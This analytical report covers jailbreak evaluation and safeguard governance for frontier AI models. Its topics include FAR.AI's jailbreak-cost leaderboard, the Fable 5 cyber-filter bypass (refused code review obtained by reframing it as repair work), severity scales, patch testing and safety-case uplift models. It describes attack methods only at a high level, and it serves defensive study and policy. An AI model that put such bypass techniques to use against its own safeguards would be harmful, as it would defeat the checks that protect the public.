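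The exact amount of $14,200 deserves little weight and can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI gives the same figure for every model and domain where its search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, although its formula depends on each model's price per query. The figure therefore looks like a common limit.

An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, and the paper's appendix estimates that cost separately:

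cost of one jailbreak ≈ price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The last term reflects the fact that ten variations on one trick are really one weakness, so a model with them is harder to break than a model with ten unrelated weaknesses. The second term depends on how the attacker works. He needs about 103 queries to be confident that a jailbreak is reliable, which is enough to distinguish one that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. He can make fewer queries by first trying each combination on eight goals and continuing only if at least four succeed. If 5% of combinations pass this check, he averages about 13 queries per combination (8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8)).

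| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

Without the quick check, the costs rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini in the four domains that broke. The models stay in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, but the order of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but by the appendix's measure cyber is the most expensive of the four that broke.

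The announcement also overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single domain, and neither of its search methods found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. All the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, techniques and graders. FAR.AI acknowledges this and recommends using the costs to compare models, not to estimate what a real criminal would pay.

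### How much to trust the grader

Three automated graders judged every answer. One checked whether the model had really complied, one checked whether the answer addressed the goal, and one measured how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it passed all three. OpenAI trains its models to respond to some dangerous requests with a related but harmless answer, and a grader that checked only for refusals would record that answer as a successful attack.

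Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the graders against 600 answers they had labelled by hand. At first, the graders wrongly accepted 2.9% of the failed attacks and missed 28.5% of the successful ones. After a second, blind reading of the 84 answers where the graders' verdicts differed from the hand labels, these rates fell to 2.3% and 23.6%. Nobody reread the other 516 answers, so the second reading could only improve the agreement.

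False acceptances hardly affect the count of universal jailbreaks, but missed successes matter much more. If the graders wrongly accept 2.3% of failed answers at random, a combination that never works has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing the first stage in a given domain. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology, where they missed a third of successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail.

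The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same graders recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. The graders probably overlook short or borderline answers more often than full ones. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is likely higher than reported, and the absence of any in biology on Grok 4.5 is less certain than it appears in the table.

The check also gives little evidence of how often the graders miss successful attacks on the strongest systems, because its 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained none after the second reading. FAR.AI argues that the graders' errors don't change the comparison between companies. That is very probably right, since there were 448 universal jailbreaks on one side and none on the other.

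No one checked whether the answers were correct. FAR.AI built the lists of harmful details from sample answers written by a jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer could repeat that model's mistakes and still score well. The people who labelled the 600 answers were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology. FAR.AI, citing Zhu and colleagues, advises developers not to rely on wrong answers for protection, but a count of jailbreaks still doesn't measure how much they would help someone build a weapon.

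### The attacks it left out

The study used only static attacks. Some combinations sent a second message after the first answer, but FAR.AI had written it in advance and did not adapt it to refusals. The researchers left out searches that adapt to the target because running them for every goal would have cost too much. They also left out AI agents that use tools, so the cyber results cover written answers, not attempted break-ins.

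These omissions matter most for the two models that withstood the attacks. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the most successful attack on Anthropic's classifier in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A model can score zero on the leaderboard and still be vulnerable to this attack, because FAR.AI excluded attacks of this kind. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

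Cisco's tests of slightly older models give some idea of how much adapting helps attackers. Help Net Security reports that attacks on Claude models succeeded in a few per cent of single-message attempts, but in 11–16% when attackers could adapt over several messages. The rate rose to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for one version of Grok 4.1. The companies rank in roughly the same order as in FAR.AI's study, although Cisco used different models and methods. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved the rate. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 with reasoning set to high, so customers who use a lower setting may be less protected than the leaderboard suggests.

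Davies and Gleave disagree about defenders' prospects. Davies expects attackers to answer each improvement with more sophisticated methods, as his own team has done, and thinks developers are far from solving the problem. Gleave doubted for a decade that anyone could solve it, but now believes defenders have the advantage, at least against people who want detailed help over many messages. To provide that help, a model has to interpret a harmful request and keep cooperating for thousands of words, which gives monitors many chances to detect it. Most of the public evidence so far supports Davies, since skilled teams keep getting past the safeguards, but doing so takes increasing effort, as would be expected if Gleave is right.

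### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its results with a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under this rule, developers should use reasonable, current safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the 67 techniques or their combinations reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack that other companies already defend against. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning, reading its activations, filtering inputs and outputs independently, training models to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's, and testing techniques in combination.

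Failing the standard shows that a system is behind its competitors, but a system that passes may still fall to an adaptive attack, as FAR.AI says clearly. The standard is therefore useful for ruling out suppliers, and FAR.AI suggests that governments write it into their purchasing rules. Governments would have to add a limit on false alarms, or a supplier could comply by refusing to discuss whole subjects. They would also need to define "readily discoverable", because a developer and a tester could easily disagree about how many resources a search must take before its results no longer count.

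The first edition leaves out open-weight models, which FAR.AI says it has never needed more than a few hours to break. *Security Stress Test*, its separate test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that the model refused every plain request, but low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous version also still worked unchanged. Hadley points out that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can do that for a copy a user has already downloaded, so a standard based on filters around the model would need different terms for open weights.

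### Replies and later comparisons

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and fix problems. The public version doesn't include their replies. Gleave said that one unnamed developer told FAR.AI that fixing a serious universal jailbreak was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as its highest priority.

FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, which matters because such comparisons go out of date within months. Other organisations have also published rankings. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), a monthly index from a company that sells security products, ranked Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. This matches FAR.AI's order, although F5 used separate tests.

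Gray Swan's tracker, launched that December, covers newer models and more kinds of failure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind, and an open model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. Google may still have the weaknesses FAR.AI found, because resisting instructions hidden in a web page is a different task from refusing a user who wants a weapon. In the tracker's tests of that second task, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

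Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with the companies it ranks. It ran the Fable 5 bounty with Anthropic and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor score suggests that the partnership didn't lead to favourable treatment, but few organisations have the skill to attack these systems, and most of those few depend on the developers for business, access or goodwill.

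## When a filter fails after release: judging the report and checking the repair

When someone reports a way past a filter that is already in use, the developer has to reproduce the finding, judge how much harm it could do, train a fix and check that the fix works. Claude Fable 5's developer did this within about three weeks of the model's release, under pressure from the US government. Much of the evidence is still private, including the original report.

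### The report and the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

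On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier.

Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without explaining the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different account from White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior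 official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Amazon said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it keeps such discussions private.

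Anthropic objected publicly that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Officials did not accept that the finding was narrow. If it was, Anthropic's argument is strong, because skilled testers keep finding some way past every company's safeguards.

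Several outsiders thought the government had overreacted. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the decision "simply cartoonish", as Nolan reports. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts more of the blame on the lack of an established process. It proposes that two government agencies receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what to make public. That process would at least have given Anthropic and the officials the same facts.

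Developers also need a way to receive such reports directly, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about its findings before the matter reached officials. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and says it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

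### Reproducing the finding

To reproduce a finding, a developer needs the model version and product tested, the full conversations, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model's answers can vary, and a technique that worked once in 50 attempts is much less reliable than one that works every time. The developer reruns the attack, checks the logs to see which layers let it through, and decides whether the filter was supposed to block the result.

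The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She read the report at Anthropic's request and believes she is the only outside expert who has. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but did the task when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

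Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) broadly agrees, but says the model in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, because a script that tests a repair often tries to trigger the flaw, so running it on unrepaired software demonstrates an attack.

Moussouris says that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. Anthropic calls it a borderline case. Anthropic's published list of what the filters should block partly supports both views. It classes fixing simple flaws as benign, but developing exploits as high-risk dual use, which the filters should stop. By that standard, the filters should have blocked the demonstration, even if the failure was minor.

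### What the technique gave an attacker

Anthropic's main evidence that the finding was minor is a comparison with weaker models. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model on which it has built some of its filters.

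If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but the results don't show what else the technique could have produced. Known or planted flaws may be easy to find, and Anthropic designed the filters to keep Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models can't. Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to that model.

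A test on harder flaws could settle this. Testers would run three systems on the same code: a weaker public model, Fable 5 with the bypass, and Mythos 5 without filters. They could then calculate:

share of extra ability unlocked = (found with the bypass − found by the weaker model) / (found without filters − found by the weaker model)

Suppose the code contains 1,000 flaws, of which the weaker model finds 400 and the unfiltered model finds 900, a difference of 500. If Fable 5 with the bypass finds 420, the bypass has restored 20 of those 500, or 4%, and Anthropic is right to call it minor. If it finds 800, the bypass has restored 400 of the 500, or 80%, and the officials' alarm was justified.

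Neither side has published such a test, and no outsider has published a replication of Anthropic's comparison. Moussouris's account contradicts the officials' claim but includes no test on harder code. There is even less evidence for another reported concern, that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected this but that the basis was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

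### Scoring severity

When the dispute began, the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a technique on four criteria and add up the scores: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain), how many kinds of attack it works for (breadth), how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack (ease of weaponisation), and how easily someone could obtain it (discoverability).

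The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a similar framework in November 2026 that scores each criterion from 0 to 3. The table applies this scoring to two invented findings, based on the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

The first is a trick posted on a public forum. A novice can use it to make a model write crude malware or look for well-known flaws, but free tools already do both. The second is an attack that took specialists months and a lot of computing power to develop. It makes the model search one widely used program for flaws as well as it could without filters. The attack needs constant expert guidance and works on no other program, but it has uncovered a serious, previously unknown flaw.

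| Criterion | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | Forum trick | Specialists' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort | 3 | 0 |
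| Discoverability | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 9 | 3 |

Adding up the scores would rank the forum trick far above the specialists' attack. Anthropic's draft prevents this by ending the scoring if capability gain is 0, so the trick is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores are. The Forum also gives capability gain the most weight and uses it to limit how high or low the other scores can move the rating.

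For the specialists' attack, by contrast, a low total understates the danger of the flaw it found. Anthropic's draft treats the calculated level as a minimum, so assessors can't lower it. They can raise it if a single output is severe enough, or if the weakness will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with other findings.

On this scale, the disagreement over Amazon's finding is almost entirely about capability gain. Moussouris found the technique easy, according to Fortune (2026), so it would probably score fairly high on discoverability. But if Anthropic's comparison holds for everything the technique can do, capability gain is 0 and the finding is informational. If the officials were right that the technique unlocked the model's full abilities, capability gain gets the top score and the rating could be critical.

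The same jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it, because capability gain is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but today every scanner detects the flaw and the score would be 0.

The baseline also includes other AI models, so one company's weak filters can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at every other company. In one sense this is right because, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out, an attacker refused by one model can take the request to another. But a low score means only that the jailbreak adds little to the danger, which could already be high.

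Critics have also pointed to omissions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS provides a common language, but its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed an organisation is. Context matters for jailbreaks too, since the same jailbreak is much more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. The article also questions whether people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose products it rates, and suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. The article's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI.

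CNAS proposes a rival scale that adds "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours but took days to extend it to longer tasks with tools. Anthropic evidently doesn't count that jailbreak as universal, since it wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal one for Fable 5.

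Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor and that the government had overreacted, but noted that Anthropic was using the episode to shape rules for the whole industry. Anthropic co-founded the Forum, and the Forum's framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware could not confirm, however, that Anthropic had helped write the new version.

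By late 2026 the scale was still a proposal. The Forum was accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then. The scale covers cyber safeguards, as Kumari explains in *Explained*, so a jailbreak of a biology filter would still have no agreed rating. Semafor reports in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the White House has its own framework for judging the cyber risks of new models but doesn't plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell what might lead to another suspension.

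### How a patch can miss the variants

A developer usually repairs a filter by retraining it on the reported attack and similar examples. Suppose, as before, that a company wants to stop its model from giving out bread recipes, and someone reports that the model will correct a faulty recipe. The company collects thousands of requests to correct bread recipes, labels them harmful and retrains the filter.

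Those examples are all requests for a correction, so the filter may learn to react to that instead of to the recipe that comes out. If so, it will block nearly every repeat of the reported trick, but it may still miss a request to finish a half-written bread recipe and may wrongly block a request to correct a soup recipe.

To reduce both errors, the company can train on several kinds of variant, together with harmless requests that resemble them. It should also leave some kinds of variant out of the training entirely and use them only for testing. New rewordings of a kind already in the training set are too easy a test. The results for the bread filter might look like this:

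| Invented test set | Old filter blocks | New filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The reported trick | 3% | 99.5% |
| Kinds of variant used in training | 10% | 97% |
| Kinds of variant left out of training | 8% | 35% |
| Older attacks that do something different | 96% | 92% |
| Harmless requests for corrections | 0.4% | 2% |

The company could truthfully say that the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But 65% of the unfamiliar variants still work, and harmless users get five times as many refusals.

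The new filter also does worse on older attacks, which can happen if the developer raises the threshold to limit the extra false alarms. The totals can understate this damage. If the filter blocks 920 of 1,000 old attacks instead of 960, the total falls by only 40, but the filter may now miss 60 attacks that it used to catch, all of which somebody already knows how to carry out, and catch 20 that it used to miss.

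### What Anthropic says about its repair

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It describes the classifier as targeting the behaviour in the report, which suggests that it does more than block particular words. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tested, how much they differed, or how well the classifier handled kinds of variant that were not in its training data. Results like these showed that the bread filter's patch was narrow.

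An attacker can retry even the reported technique. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, he would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If so, retrying would gain him little, but no outsider has published a check of that claim either.

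When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Someone who repeats Amazon's test on the repaired product may therefore still get much the same help. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of blocking only what weaker models can't do. It also means the repair protects the public only if the technique could have unlocked more than Amazon's report showed.

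Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which are on its own list of uses the filters should allow. It gave no figure for the increase, so customers can't tell how disruptive it is. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. She appears to have been right about the second point, but whether she was right about the first depends on how the classifier handles variants.

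The later revision of the biology filter, by contrast, reduced the number of fallbacks.

### What outsiders have retested

The strongest outside check is by CAISI, the American government's testing institute, because it covered the filters before and after the repair. The public knows about it only from Anthropic, which wrote in one sentence that CAISI researchers tested both versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its methods or results.

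Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, citing Anthropic, mentions the praise only in connection with the new safeguards. In Anthropic's sentence, the praise also covers the old safeguards, which had let Amazon's technique through, so it doesn't show that the new ones are better. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the figure of over 99%, but Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI did so.

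*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI searched Fable 5 after the repair and found no universal jailbreak. This is useful evidence about the repaired product, but it is not a retest of Amazon's technique. A bypass that worked every time, but on only one kind of task, would not have counted as universal. The bounty before launch was also aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, and it tested the filters before the repair.

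A proper retest would give an outside team both versions of the filter and the original report. The team would write its own variants without showing them to the developer, run them on both versions, and publish the block rate for each kind of variant and the false-alarm rate on ordinary coding requests. It could publish these rates without releasing any of the prompts.

### Routine checks after the repair

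A repaired weakness can return when the developer changes something else. A regression test checks for this by rerunning a stored collection of known attacks and comparing the results with earlier ones. Developers need to run it after every update to the filter, the main model, the fallback model or the tools the model can use.

A new main model can weaken protection even if the filter stays the same. A probe trained on the old model's activations may not work on the new one. A more capable model may also decode a cipher that its predecessor couldn't, so a stored attack that used to produce nonsense can start producing useful answers. And if the developer replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback, flagged requests go to a model that may give more help.

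The developer should run each attack many times, because an attack that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰). The developer should also keep some of the collected attacks out of the filter's training data. Otherwise the filter may pass the test only because it was trained on the same attacks.

Regression tests don't show whether the filter is running everywhere it should be. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it offered the model through its developer platform, Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and planned to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. If each of these seven access routes has two filters and two kinds of account, the developer needs to check all 28 combinations, because a correct setting on one doesn't show that the others are correct.

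A simple coverage check sends a harmless test request through every combination to confirm that the filter flags it, as instructed. Antivirus companies have long tested their products in a similar way, with a harmless file that the products detect by agreement. Sending one test request an hour through each of the 28 combinations takes only 672 requests a day. Some customers have permission to bypass certain filters, so the check should also confirm that nobody else is exempt.

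Test requests miss any route that the developer forgot to list, but the developer can detect one by comparing the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter scored. If the model answered 10 million requests and the filter scored 9.4 million, 600,000 went unchecked, and the developer has to find out whether each had an approved exemption. This comparison might have revealed much sooner that Anthropic's weapons filters were not running on its contractors' chats, a gap that lasted eleven months.

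The check should also cover what reaches the user, because the system may keep sending an answer after the filter has flagged it, as happened in Anthropic's first large bounty.

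## From test results to a decision to release

After testing its filters, before a launch or after a repair, a developer has to decide whether the results are good enough to offer the model to the public. It can't decide from a miss rate or a count of red-teaming hours alone, because the risk also depends on how many people would attack the model, how long they would keep trying and how much harm each success would cause.

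SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that release decisions were largely improvised in 2026. Anthropic decided on its own to give selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos, and officials passed on their doubts about Fable 5's safeguards informally. Researchers have proposed several more orderly ways to decide.

### Five steps, applied to one filter

The UK AI Security Institute recommends a procedure with five steps. Suppose an invented company wants to release a chemistry assistant with a filter against weapons requests:

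1. **Requirement.** A novice with less than $30,000 must not get useful answers to more than 5 of 100 weapons questions in two weeks. The company assumes that he works alone and can't get an account that is exempt from the filter.
2. **Plan.** The company lists its system safeguards (the filter), which limit what a user can get from the model, and its access safeguards (identity checks and bans), which keep attackers out. It also lists maintenance safeguards, here a bounty and weekly retraining, which keep the others effective.
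3. **Evidence.** The company's own red team gets 3 useful answers in two weeks, but an outside laboratory gets 9.
4. **Regular reassessment.** The company will repeat the tests every three months, whenever it changes the main model, and whenever someone reports a jailbreak that scores high for severity.
5. **Decision.** The company judges whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment justify a release.

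The outside result does not meet the requirement, so the company retrains the filter. The laboratory designs new attacks and gets 4 answers, so the company can now argue that it meets the requirement. The institute recommends asking outsiders to criticize that argument and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

Without the laboratory, the company would have released the weaker filter. This supports the institute's advice that third parties should gather the evidence or at least assess it. But the company still chooses the limit of 5 in 100, and none of these steps shows that this limit is low enough.

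### A safety case for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The example by Clymer and colleagues tries to derive the limit from the harm that attackers could do. The UK institute produced it with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, the research programme MATS, and MIT. Their hypothetical developer makes three main claims:

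1. Only one route to harm, such as helping novices make a particular weapon, could raise the risk above a threshold, T.
2. The risk from that route will stay below T if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures.
3. The safeguards will remain in place and keep working.

Most of the testing supports the second claim. Experts write harmful requests that cover each stage of the route, and the developer hides these requests from the team that builds the filters. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them. They earn more if they succeed and own no shares in the company, so they don't gain from a launch.

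Each red teamer's results form a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer adds the time penalties for bans, combines the curves and extrapolates them.

The developer also patches its filters during the test, after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Otherwise a red teamer who found one jailbreak could use it on the whole list in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could use only a few answers a day and that the developer would patch the jailbreak within a day. The second assumption is optimistic, since Fable 5 did not return with a retrained classifier until about three weeks after Amazon's report.

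### How the uplift model works

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI model adds to what attackers would do without it:

uplift = R(protected model) − R(no model)

R = a × D × Σ f(t) × p(t)

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. f(t) is the share of attackers who give up after time t, and p(t) is their chance of having succeeded by then. The original formula uses an integral over continuous time instead of a sum.

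The safeguards affect only p(t), by slowing the attacker down:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of useful requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected model, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. The equation means that an attacker who has obtained r answers has the same chance of success with either model, but takes longer to get them from the protected one.

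Suppose the invented company's red team spends an average of 1.5 days on evasion per answer. It is also banned once every ten answers, and each ban delays it by 5 days, which adds an average of half a day per answer. An attacker who could get one useful answer a day from the unprotected model would now need three days per answer, so three months of work would produce what one month did before.

| Attacker gives up after | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
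|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 12 months | 1 | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.041 | 0.45 | 0.066 |

The protected model adds 0.066 − 0.041 = 0.025 successes per year, or one every 40 years. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the uplift is $25 million a year, compared with $409 million for the unprotected model. With T set at $50 million, the company can release the assistant.

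### Which inputs are measured and which are guessed

Only E(r) comes directly from testing the safeguards, and even that curve is partly an extrapolation. Tests of the model's abilities inform Q and the success rates with the unprotected model, though experts must turn the scores into probabilities. The number of attempts, the attackers' patience, the damage and the success rates without AI are expert judgements, made with little evidence because such attempts are rare and secret.

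The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Where the input comes from | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $25 million |
| 30 attempts per year instead of 10 | Expert judgement | $75 million |
| Four of the ten attackers persist for 12 months, and three for each shorter period | Expert judgement | $52 million |
| A new model doubles every success rate with the unprotected model | Ability tests and expert judgement | $91 million |
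| An attacker spends 60 days finding a universal jailbreak, then evades the filter at no cost | Red-teaming | $181 million |
| Someone publishes that jailbreak, so evasion costs nothing | Monitoring after release | $409 million |

Every change moves the result above the threshold. In the original example, the company could tolerate at most 20 attempts a year, so its decision is sound only if the true number is no more than twice the experts' estimate of 10. That accuracy is hard to expect when the experts are guessing about secret behaviour.

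The universal jailbreak shows why the developer needs the whole curve and can't rely on an average. Getting thirty answers takes 60 days of evasion in both cases, but with the universal jailbreak later answers require no further evasion. Assuming a 12% chance of success after ten months with the unprotected model, the uplift is seven times as high with the universal jailbreak, and most of the increase comes from the more patient attackers.

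Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risk model's assumptions are false, but say that developers can choose cautious versions of them. One false assumption is that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If the assistant's release also encouraged five more people to try, the uplift in the original example would be $58 million. The researchers call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is more helpful than having no model.

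The risk model is more reliable for comparing filters than for approving a release. In the original example, the filter removes about 94% of the uplift regardless of the number of attempts or the damage per success, as long as releasing the AI model doesn't change either. The company could therefore rank two filters without estimating those two numbers, although it would still need estimates of the attackers' patience and success rates.

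A simpler approach is to set a fixed test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Before releasing a model that could substantially help novices with chemical or biological weapons, developers would have to verify that red-teamers can't find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers exist, but the result depends on who does the red-teaming and what counts as universal. METR warns that its example safeguards may not be sufficient.

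### Watching the risk after release

A safety case can stop being true the day after launch, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore describes a continuous signal of risk. Red teamers with the same budget a novice would have keep attacking the live system and searching the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. The developer puts the new evasion times into the uplift model. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold T, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

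Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this response. They test that limit with a simulation in which attackers start at random times and a universal jailbreak then suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Even with full help from the model, an attacker needs time to finish, so in their example annual risk takes three months to pass T, and a response within one month is fast enough.

The three-month figure comes from invented inputs, and the reasoning works only when harm takes a long time to cause. If an attacker could cause a disaster within days of getting a jailbreak, a one-month limit would be useless. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases for future work. Their method is therefore better suited to a weapon that takes months to make than to a fast cyberattack.

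The evidence for the third main claim, that the safeguards will stay in place, is also thin. The developer promises to maintain them and argues that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. But safeguards can be missing by accident, as they were on Anthropic's contractor chats, so a stronger case would include checks that they cover all the traffic they are meant to.

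### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

Even if every developer wrote a good safety case, customers and governments could not easily compare the cases. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, addressed this problem for biology in June 2026 with *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper makes seven recommendations, which it says developers can act on now.

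Two of them concern comparison between companies. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once the safeguards are bypassed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one possible benchmark, which measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and whether it answers safe ones.

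GovAI's reporting format would have made Anthropic's August revision of Fable 5's biology filter much easier to judge. Anthropic reported 85% fewer fallbacks, while the format would have called for false-positive rates and evidence of robustness. The separate report on robustness is essential because developers can train on shared benchmarks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, in *AI Security Leaderboard*, could set the minimum robustness required against known attacks.

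GovAI also wants a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model. Suppose the invented company sells its assistant through a website with the full filter, through a cloud service with only an input filter, and to approved laboratories with no filter. A single score for the model would be right for at most one of these products.

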